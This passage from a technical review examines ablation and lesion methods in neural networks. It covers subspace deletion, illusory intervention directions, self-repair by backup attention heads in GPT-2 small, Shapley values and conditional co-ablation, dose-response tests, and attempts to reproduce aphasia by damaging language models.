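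Rotation can fail to separate two values because the directions that a network uses for them need not be perpendicular. Suppose a network writes a along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6). If a = 4 and b = 5, the activity is (8, 3), and the network recovers b as h₂/0.6 and a as h₁ − 4h₂/3. Deleting the first axis destroys a and leaves b at 5. But deleting the second axis, the only one perpendicular to the first, removes b and also changes the recovered a from 4 to 8. A general linear map can use the two slanted directions as axes, so either value can be removed without changing the other.

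### Mixed selectivity, distributed coding and superposition

These three terms describe different things, but researchers often use them all for networks whose neurons are hard to interpret, and sometimes treat them as evidence against modules.

A neuron has **mixed selectivity** if it responds to several features or tasks. A feature has **distributed coding** if many neurons represent it together. The two-neuron example has both, because each neuron responds to a and b and each value depends on both neurons, but neither property prevents a clean separation.

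**Superposition** means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The two-neuron example does not need it, because it has two features and two dimensions. If three features share a plane, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, deleting one weakens the network's readout of each of the others by a quarter.

Even so, whole functions may be separable. In a network with four dimensions, for example, three grammatical features could share one plane and three features of meaning could share another, perpendicular plane. Deleting the first plane would remove the grammatical features and leave the others untouched. Superposition is an obstacle only when features from different functions share the same dimensions. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to delete subspaces and test both functions, because none of the three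 terms describes the effects of a deletion.

### Retrieval tests in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to trained vision and language models. According to their abstract, content separates from style, and grammar from meaning, "under subspace ablation". In the main text, however, they report task accuracy after ablation only for the recurrent networks. For the other models they report retrieval tests, which check whether similar items are close together in a subspace, and in the discussion they propose behavioural tests as the next step.

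For vision, the researchers combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles to make 10,000 test images. They trained Q on other images to place pictures of the same scene close together in a content subspace and pictures in the same style close together in a style subspace. They then found each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace.

With a linear map, images of the same style in Swin-Base, a vision transformer, were 16.1 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace. Images with the same content were 5.3 times as common among neighbours in the content subspace as in the style subspace. Rotation gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and sets of neurons gave 1.1 and 1.0, which is almost no separation. Most other designs followed the same pattern, but in ResNets the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

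For language, each test sentence had one true match among 70 decoys. In the grammar test, the match had the same structure but different words, and the decoys were paraphrases. In the meaning test, the match was a paraphrase, and the decoys had the same structure but different words. The score is the correct subspace's success minus the other subspace's, divided by the correct subspace's success. GPT-2 XL scored 0.00 for grammar with sets of neurons, 0.85 with rotation and 0.95 with a linear map. The scores for meaning were 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79. Paraphrases often repeat words, which probably made the meaning test easier.

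The style subspace also predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content subspace did, while the content subspace was better for higher visual areas. In the language areas of the cortex, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the grammar subspace, although the model's full activity predicted it best. Yet a study of the human language network that Saha and colleagues cite found no reliable separation between grammar and word meaning in individual voxels. Predicting an area's activity from a subspace does not show that the area uses the same division.

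Retrieval shows that a model contains information in a form that a linear map can separate, but the model may not use it in that form. Stretching is a particular concern because it can change which neighbours are nearest. Some maps in the vision experiments had condition numbers around 10,000, so a faint signal that hardly affects the model could dominate the distances after stretching.

Deletions in a language model provide more direct evidence, though for a narrower distinction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes learned groups of eight directions in Mistral-7B, including one for months and one for weekdays. Removing the activity in the month group lowered the model's average probability of producing a month from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, and removing the activity in the weekday group lowered the probability of a weekday from 90.0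 to 45.2 per cent. Removing either group's activity had almost no effect on the other kind of word, and neither did subtracting a random vector of the same size.

### Directions the network may not use

A flexible search might find a direction that separates two tasks when the researcher intervenes on it, even though the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units and its output are:

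h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 affects the output but is always 0. Only unit 3 does the copying.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the activity along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for an input of 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but unit 3 has not changed. The intervention used the information in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which is normally silent.

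Deletion alone does not answer the objection, because it has the same weakness here. Deleting that direction changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, just as it would if the researcher deleted unit 3.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, where the right next word is "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to change which name the model preferred. Replacing the activity along this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while replacing the whole layer's activity slightly increased it. The reduction was only 13.5 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers. A direction they found in the residual stream kept most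 of its effect after the same step, falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They argue that even unit 3 in the copying network would fail the check, because removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only 20 per cent of the effect. But the effect is reduced only if the researcher uses the shortened remainder as it is. Treating the remainder as a new direction and patching along it restores the full effect. The copying network is also a poor test of the check because it has only one output, so every direction that affects the output has the same connected part.

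Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. The learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half would matter. Either way, this direction is not good evidence that the layer normally carries the information.

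Replacing part of a network's state can have a larger effect than replacing the whole state, because other parts can have opposite effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. For instance, if replacing one part raises a score by 3 and replacing the other lowers it by 2, replacing both raises it by about 1. A search that favours large effects will choose the first part. In one small language model, a direction trained to have a large effect moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. Changing only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole state, removed most of the excess across the models they tested.

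Saha and colleagues' objective is less open to this problem, because it trains Q to find subspaces that contain enough information for each task, not to make deletions harmful. They also measured the harm on new trials, so the result can't be a quirk of the training trials. But during training they kept the version of Q that did best on a proxy for the DDI, which favours large effects to some extent and will tend to make the final scores somewhat too high.

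Deletion identifies some directions that contain information the network can do without. In the motion and colour networks, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted each kind of evidence, accounting for about 77 per cent of the variance. Deleting either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that a powerful enough nonlinear map can, under certain assumptions, match any proposed set of variables to a network. Q is linear and so has much less freedom, and Saha and colleagues tested whether that freedom was enough to create the result. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they made 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The random maps had an average DDI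 of 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. No control map matched the DDI of the learned map for its network.

These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the double dissociation, but they do not rule out a learned direction that mixes disconnected and silent parts, as in the copying network. The recurrent networks probably have less room for such directions than the GPT-2 layer does. In that layer, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity cannot affect anything later. In the recurrent networks, 256 neurons feed back into the same 256, so there need not be any directions without a later effect, although training could still leave some with little influence.

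Deletion may also do harm by putting the network in states it does not normally reach. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network whose normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that several common interventions move real networks away from their normal states. This is sometimes harmless, but it sometimes activates pathways that are usually silent. In a recurrent network, each altered state also affects the next one. Comparing the network's states after a deletion with its normal states would show how serious the problem is. But general disruption is unlikely to explain the motion and colour results, because each deletion left the other judgement within four percentage points of normal.

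## Attention heads whose removal other heads make up for

Ablating a component can do too little harm as well as too much, because other components may make up for the loss. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the component never mattered. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small on the task that Makelov and colleagues used, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

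### The heads that copy the name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model arrives at this word and identified 26 attention heads with a role in the task. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

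The score is the logit, a number the model computes for each possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities. On average, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the repeated one, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap between the logits shrank by only 5 per cent.

After the ablation, new heads were copying the name to the output. The eight with the most direct influence on the output are called backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of them behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do after the ablation, and they may do other things before it.

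### Early reports of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a particular player is known for, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred answer. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to that logit. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

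This self-repair happens within a single run of the model, unlike the recovery in Chang and Lambon Ralph's network, which required retraining. To measure it, researchers need to know a component's direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to the right token's logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this definition:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

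If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary training text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

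Some of this repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream, not from other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the stream by a number that grows with the stream's overall size. Suppose the components together contribute 20 towards the right token and the divisor is 10, for a logit of 2. Removing a head that supplies 1 of the 20 would lower the logit to 1.9 if the divisor stayed at 10. But if the stream shrinks and the divisor falls to 9.8, the logit is 19/9.8, or about 1.94, so it drops by about 40 per cent less than expected. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

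### When either part is enough

The simplest redundant system has two parts, A and B, and works if either is intact. The table compares it with a system that needs both parts. A system scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one part | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating one part | 0 | 1 |
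| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Ablating the parts of the redundant system one at a time gives a loss of 0 for each, the same as for a useless part. In the other system, ablating either part gives a loss of 1, so the losses add up to 2, even though the system can lose at most 1 in total.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit so that it adds up correctly. Imagine building the system one part at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what a given part adds:

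Shapley value of part i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, v is the score, S is the set of parts already in place when i arrives, and the sum runs over all n! orders. If either part is enough, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, these values are reversed, so A's average is ½ in both cases.

So the Shapley value gives a redundant part some credit, but it can't distinguish a spare from an indispensable part. Two parts that each add half of the score independently would also get ½. The interaction term separates all three cases:

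interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This equals −1 (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) if either part alone is enough, +1 (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) if both are needed, and 0 if the parts contribute independently.

Neuroscientists have applied the Shapley value to brain lesions, which often damage several regions at once. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested it, among other methods, on simulated deficits, 41 of which depended on one region and 50 on two. Real patients are harder to analyse because they provide only a few of the combinations of damaged and intact regions in the formula. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) studied 148 people with recent strokes. With eight regions in each hemisphere, there were 2⁸ = 256 combinations per hemisphere but fewer than 80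 patients. They therefore trained a statistical model to predict the missing scores.

That model's predictions came within three points of the real score for just over half of the patients, compared with about a third by chance. The results also depended on whether the model was given the percentage of each region that was damaged or only a label of "damaged" or "intact". With the preferred type of model, the two versions ranked the regions so differently that the correlation between the rankings was −0.21 on the left and −0.05 on the right. Shapley values from patients may therefore depend as much on the predictions as on the brain.

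Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, used the method on 272 patients and 150 regions and fibre tracts, estimating the values from 1,000 random orders. The largest contributions to movement of the left arm and leg came from fibre pathways on the right, including the corticospinal tract, which carries movement commands to the spinal cord. This fits the known anatomy. Their predictive model classified 95 per cent of patients correctly, but only 30 patients had weakness on the left, so predicting that no patient had it would have been right 89 per cent of the time.

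In an artificial network, researchers can remove combinations of parts and measure the effects directly. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* did this for the neurons and connections of one network. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional part, and for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small it is 2¹⁴⁴.

### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already knows the main heads can ask a narrower question. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July, look for heads that become more important once the name movers are gone:

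1. Ablate one candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the three name movers, then the candidate as well, and measure how much the output changes when the candidate goes.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second.
4. Do this for each of the other 141 heads and rank them by the result.

In the redundant toy system, removing A raises the effect of ablating B from 0 to 1, so B scores 1, while a useless part scores 0. The method measures changes across all possible next tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to specify which name is right. Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve three or four heads, so the researcher can get this total without testing every combination.

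To test whether the ranking picks out the eight known backups, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model gave 0.60, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.94. Part of this improvement comes from how backups were defined. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight for their influence after the name movers were removed, which puts a method that uses only the intact model at a disadvantage.

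The controls are more persuasive. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt performance on the task, and in how much it changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, the score fell to 0.40 on average, no better than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The random sets serve the same purpose as random lesions in lesion network mapping.

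Another experiment tested whether the response of these heads preserves the right answer. The researchers ablated the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't compensate. On these prompts, the gap between the two names was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the name movers. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced the gap by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups reduced it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads by 0.27, though the random results varied widely.

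The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, higher scores were associated with more repair as measured by freezing, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method to fill in missing induction heads in eight other models. It did better than choosing random heads in all eight, but better than simply taking each model's next strongest induction heads in only five.

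### Opposition already present

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much of what looks like repair is not repair. Suppose that one component adds 10 to the right token's logit, and a later one always subtracts 70 per cent of what the first adds. Together they add 3. Ablating the first therefore lowers the logit by 3 instead of 10. The second component has followed the same rule throughout, but the result looks as if something had repaired the other 7. Rushing and Nanda had already found individual neurons that behave like this, and Ahmad and colleagues propose it as the general explanation.

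A single ablation can't distinguish a fixed rule from a reserve that switches on in an emergency, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the amount of disturbance. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If a component's activity is a on the prompt and a′ on the partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

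The dose is +1 when the component keeps its normal value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes the partner's value. At each dose they measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer. A reserve would stay flat and then jump. They predict a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

A component with a negative γ contributes more as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

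The researchers tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They had selected components that write words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components.

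Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others to within about 9 per cent of each component's range, which counts against a sudden switch. The response isn't exactly linear, though, because interpolating linearly between neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the fitted lines no longer apply.

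Ahmad and colleagues then tried the task with the two names in GPT-2 small. They varied two of the name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for one of the negative name movers, and the next steepest was −0.13. "Opposition" describes that negative name mover well, since this head lowers the right name's logit in the intact model and lowers it less when the name movers write less.

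"Counterweight" is a poor description of the backups. A negative slope shows that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, not that it ever worked against the right answer. If b = 1 and γ = −0.5, the head contributes 0.5 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 1.5 at a dose of −1, so it adds to the right name's lead at all three doses. The seven "counterweights" even include the third name mover. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backups also added to the gap between the names, directly contributing 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation. The dose experiments are evidence against backups that do nothing until the name movers fail, but they are compatible with backups that respond gradually.

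The two methods may also find different heads. Conditional co-ablation gives high scores to heads whose effects grow. If a negative name mover opposes the answer less, its effect shrinks, so it gets a low score even though the change helps to preserve the answer.

### Zero, an average or another input

The dose also shows how much the usual replacement values can differ. Suppose a component's activity is 6 on the prompt and 2 on the partner prompt, so the midpoint is 4.

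| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Average over many inputs | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Value on another input | 3 | −0.5 |
| Value on the partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Replacing the activity with zero here gives more than the opposite signal. If the activities had been 6 and 5, zero would have given a dose of −11. A researcher who uses the same replacement on every prompt may therefore be giving very different doses. In GPT-2 small, replacing a name mover's output with its average typically gave a dose near 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40 per cent of pairs for one of the two heads and in 8 per cent for the other.

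The size of the disturbance also depends on what replaces the component's activity. If the activity has mean μ and standard deviation σ across inputs, replacing it with zero produces an average squared change of μ² + σ². Replacing it with its mean produces σ², and replacing it with its value on another random input produces 2σ². With μ = 10 and σ = 1, these are 101, 1 and 2.

Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with an average rather than zero, because later components may rely on the constant part of an output and because zero gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names, since an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name appears twice. However, an average may be a value that no real input produces. A value from another input avoids that problem, but it can carry misleading information, such as a different name. Results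 also vary with the input chosen, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

Rushing and Nanda compared the three kinds of ablation on a head in a small model, Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The final divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value from another input, 99 per cent when they used the average and 100 per cent when they used zero. In some cases, ablating the head with zero raised the right token's logit even though the head itself had been raising it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero or holding the divisor constant during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors constant, their score for finding the backup heads rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so rescaling doesn't explain that result.

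### Controls of the same size

Some places in a network may be fragile to any disturbance, whatever value replaces their output. Kousar and Zia tested this on MambaVision, a family of image networks, in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026). Some of MambaVision's blocks use attention, and others use Mamba, which processes the parts of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average. As a control, they shuffled the resulting changes among the units, which kept the total size the same. If the real ablation changes four units by 3, −1, 0 and 2, for example, the control might change them by 0, 2, 3 and −1. The total squared change is 14 in both cases, but only the real ablation removes what the block computed.

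In the smallest MambaVision network, ablating a block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points on 50,000 images. The controls did almost the same damage, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.016 points more, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.044 points more to 0.016 points less. A researcher who ranked the blocks by lost accuracy would mostly be ranking how fragile each position is.

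The same test found specific losses in two networks that use only attention. Ablating a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than its control in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. These networks also lose more from any ablation, so the raw differences exaggerate the contrast with MambaVision. The ratio of specific to total damage was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision network, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

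Removing several blocks at once caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Ablating all six attention blocks in the smallest network caused a loss of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the individual losses. Ablating all six Mamba blocks caused a loss of 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Across three sizes of network, the ratio of combined loss to summed individual losses ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

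Some of that excess could arise because disturbances in the same direction add up. Kousar and Zia therefore used controls that shuffled neighbouring blocks in the same way, so that the disturbances still lined up. In the smallest network, the controls' combined damage was 2.5 times the sum of their individual damage for the attention blocks and 1.6 times for the Mamba blocks. The real ablations did far more damage, so each group does something that its remaining blocks can largely keep doing when only one is missing. Of the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions, only one pair's removal did significantly more damage than its control, so the extra damage from removing the other three is not good evidence of backup.

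## Language models damaged to produce symptoms of aphasia

Several studies damage language models and compare the models' output with the speech of people with aphasia. Some conclude that damage to certain parts reproduces Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful phrases but understand fairly well. Damage to other parts supposedly reproduces Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense and understanding is poor. This would suggest that the models handle grammar and meaning in different places.

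### Experts for grammar and experts for meaning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used OLMoE, a model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. They overwrote one expert's weights with random numbers, tested the model on grammar and meaning, then restored the expert and moved on to the next. In the grammar test, the model had to give the grammatical sentence in each of 26,000 pairs a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The meaning test compared the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

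Damaging the 1,024 experts one at a time lowered the grammar score in 1,020 cases and the meaning score in 551, usually by very little. Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by these drops, set aside four that were in the top 15 for both tests, and damaged the others in groups. Damaging the top 10 per cent of the grammar list, about 100 experts, cut accuracy on the grammar test from 75.4 to 57.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Damaging the top 10 per cent of the meaning list cut the correlation with people's ratings from 0.57 to 0.11.

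These results don't establish a double dissociation, because the paper reports the effect of damaging each group only on the test used to select it. Excluding the shared experts also makes the two functions look more separate than they are.

Wang and colleagues base their comparison with patients on examples. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged grammar experts wrote "classic" five times in a row, which they liken to Broca's aphasia. The model with damaged meaning experts produced an offer to explain "the process of a process", which they liken to Wernicke's aphasia. But damaged language models often repeat themselves, so one answer of each kind is weak evidence that the damage was specific to grammar or meaning.

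Wang and colleagues then froze the damaged grammar experts and trained the rest of the model on everyday dialogues, which raised grammar accuracy to 65.4 per cent. Training on other items from the grammar test raised it to 98.9 per cent, well above the undamaged model's score. Most of that gain must come from practice on the test, so it is weak evidence of how far the lost function recovered.

### Parts that matter for imitating patients

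Much of the same team tried another way of choosing parts in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They trained OLMoE, and a similar model without experts, to imitate transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia. They did the same separately for Wernicke's aphasia. During this training they gave each part of the model a score:

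score = Σ |gradient × weight|

The sum covers all the weights in the part and all the training steps. The gradient measures how quickly the model's error changes as a weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. The researchers then damaged the highest-scoring parts, up to 2 per cent of the total.

People with aphasia mostly use ordinary words, so a part can score highly because it helps to produce any English at all. This may be why the Broca and Wernicke parts of the model without experts had very similar roles in grammar tests, and why damaging the chosen parts did more harm than damaging an equal number of random ones.

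To check that the two types could be told apart, the team trained a classifier on the speech of 11 people with aphasia. The classifier assigned 80 to 95 per cent of the models' outputs to the intended type. These outputs came from the models that had learned to imitate patients, not from the damaged ones.

The damaged models took a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored from 0 to 100. Scores fell as the damage increased, but the intact models scored only about 94. The cut-off for aphasia is 93.8, so a tiny loss of any kind would count as aphasia. The score also measures the severity of aphasia but not its type. The evidence for type is a few examples, such as OLMoE answering "Yes" to "How are you today?" after damage to its Broca experts.

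### The Text Aphasia Battery

Roll and colleagues made a stricter comparison in May 2026 by damaging every layer in turn and scoring models and people on the same list of symptoms. They used five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has seven weight matrices, four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the feed-forward neurons (gate, up and down). The gate and up matrices set the neurons' activity, and the down matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The researchers damaged one matrix at a time, setting 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its weights to zero.

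They then gave the models 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test they had adapted for written answers. Five prompts ask for a story or description, five ask the model to pick a word from six options, five are yes-or-no questions and five ask it to repeat something exactly. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent in 112,426 outputs from damaged models and 6,000 samples from people. The human samples were 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

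At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8 per cent after attention damage. Feed-forward damage more often produced unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage produced relatively more problems with fluency and word forms.

Roll and colleagues measured the difference between the mixtures as a distance:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²)

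Each d is the difference, in percentage points, in how often one symptom occurs. If two symptoms differed by 3 and 2 points and the others did not differ, the distance would be √13, or about 3.6. The actual distance was 3.73, about the same as the effect of moving from one level of damage to the next. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance.

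The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to identify the damage in a particular case. Given the symptoms from one damaged matrix, a classifier could tell attention from feed-forward damage in a new model only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When another model, Gemma 4, scored some of the outputs, its scores also showed a difference between key and feed-forward damage, but not in the same symptoms.

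Symptoms involving meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, while those involving fluency and word forms peaked with damage about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers may handle the details of producing text. But the peaks for fluency and word forms are based on very rare symptoms, and damage to an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

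### Symptoms before and after the damage

The models' symptoms differed considerably from those of people. Gemini marked the meaning as unclear in 45.2 per cent of the human samples and 14.4 per cent of the damaged models' outputs. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human samples and 0.3 per cent of the outputs. Repetition was more common in the models, at 43.4 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent for people.

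The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. Speech-language pathologists labelled 561 texts by hand. Of the 306 texts from people, 50 fitted the description of a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 texts from models did.

Many of the models' symptoms were present before the damage. The table shows how often an average symptom of each kind appeared in stories and descriptions.

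| Kind of symptom | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word sounds or forms | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely. The figures of 59.4 and 56.8 per cent therefore don't measure the share of outputs that the damage harmed. The averages also include mild damage and damage to late layers, which did little, so they hide some severe effects. In one Gemma model, deleting the key matrices in the first 13 layers cut the average answer from 27 words to three, while deleting the same number of weights at random left it at 27.

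The comparison between attention and feed-forward damage is less affected because it uses the same models, layers and levels of damage for both. Subtracting the intact models' symptoms also gave a similar result.

### One layer or several

Roll and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters. Ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components had very little effect. But when they damaged the gate matrices in several layers at once, removing a quarter of the weights, repetition appeared in 41 per cent of outputs, compared with 2 per cent after the same damage to the key matrices.

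One explanation is that the remaining layers compensate for the loss of one, as other attention heads do for the name movers in GPT-2 small. But the same result could occur without redundancy. Suppose each damaged layer adds 3 units of disruption and symptoms appear only above 10. Damaging one layer then causes no symptoms, while damaging four adds 12 units and causes clear symptoms. The layers contribute independently, but they look like backups for one another if the test registers only visible symptoms.

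To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to compare the combined and separate losses on a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer, and include controls of the same size, like those Kousar and Zia used.

The result comes from 12 conditions in one larger model, so it does not show that larger models in general are more resistant. That model had also been trained to follow instructions, and in the smaller models this training alone reduced symptoms by 81 per cent.

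In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, damaging the gate matrix in layer 7 lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 52.5 percentage points. Damaging layers 18 and 28 had no net effect, since the average drop across all three layers was 17.5 points, exactly a third of the drop for layer 7. This result also complicates the comparison. Accuracy did not fall in a similar 20-item test of the seven-billion-parameter model, but that test covered only a middle layer and could have missed a vulnerable layer near the start.

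### Sets of attention heads

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose loss produces a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier to sort text into five classes: speech without aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two milder types, and "model scrambles". The last class covers faults such as stray brackets and endless loops, which experts had found in earlier attempts to simulate aphasia. The classifier correctly labelled 83.3 per cent of the transcripts held back from its training.

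The search works as follows:

1. Ask the model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. Ablate one head at a time, and rank the heads by how likely the classifier thinks it is that the answer shows the target type.
2. Ablate the heads together, adding them in that order, until the probability passes 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep it above 0.5.

The researchers tried this with 11 models, two prompts and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), for a total of 66 settings. The search reached its target in 54 of them, including 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. In Llama-2-13B-chat, for example, ablating 101 heads reduced the story of Cinderella to a fragment about telling a tale. In the seven models where the researchers compared search methods, human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90 per cent of answers,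 so the outputs were not just fooling the classifier.

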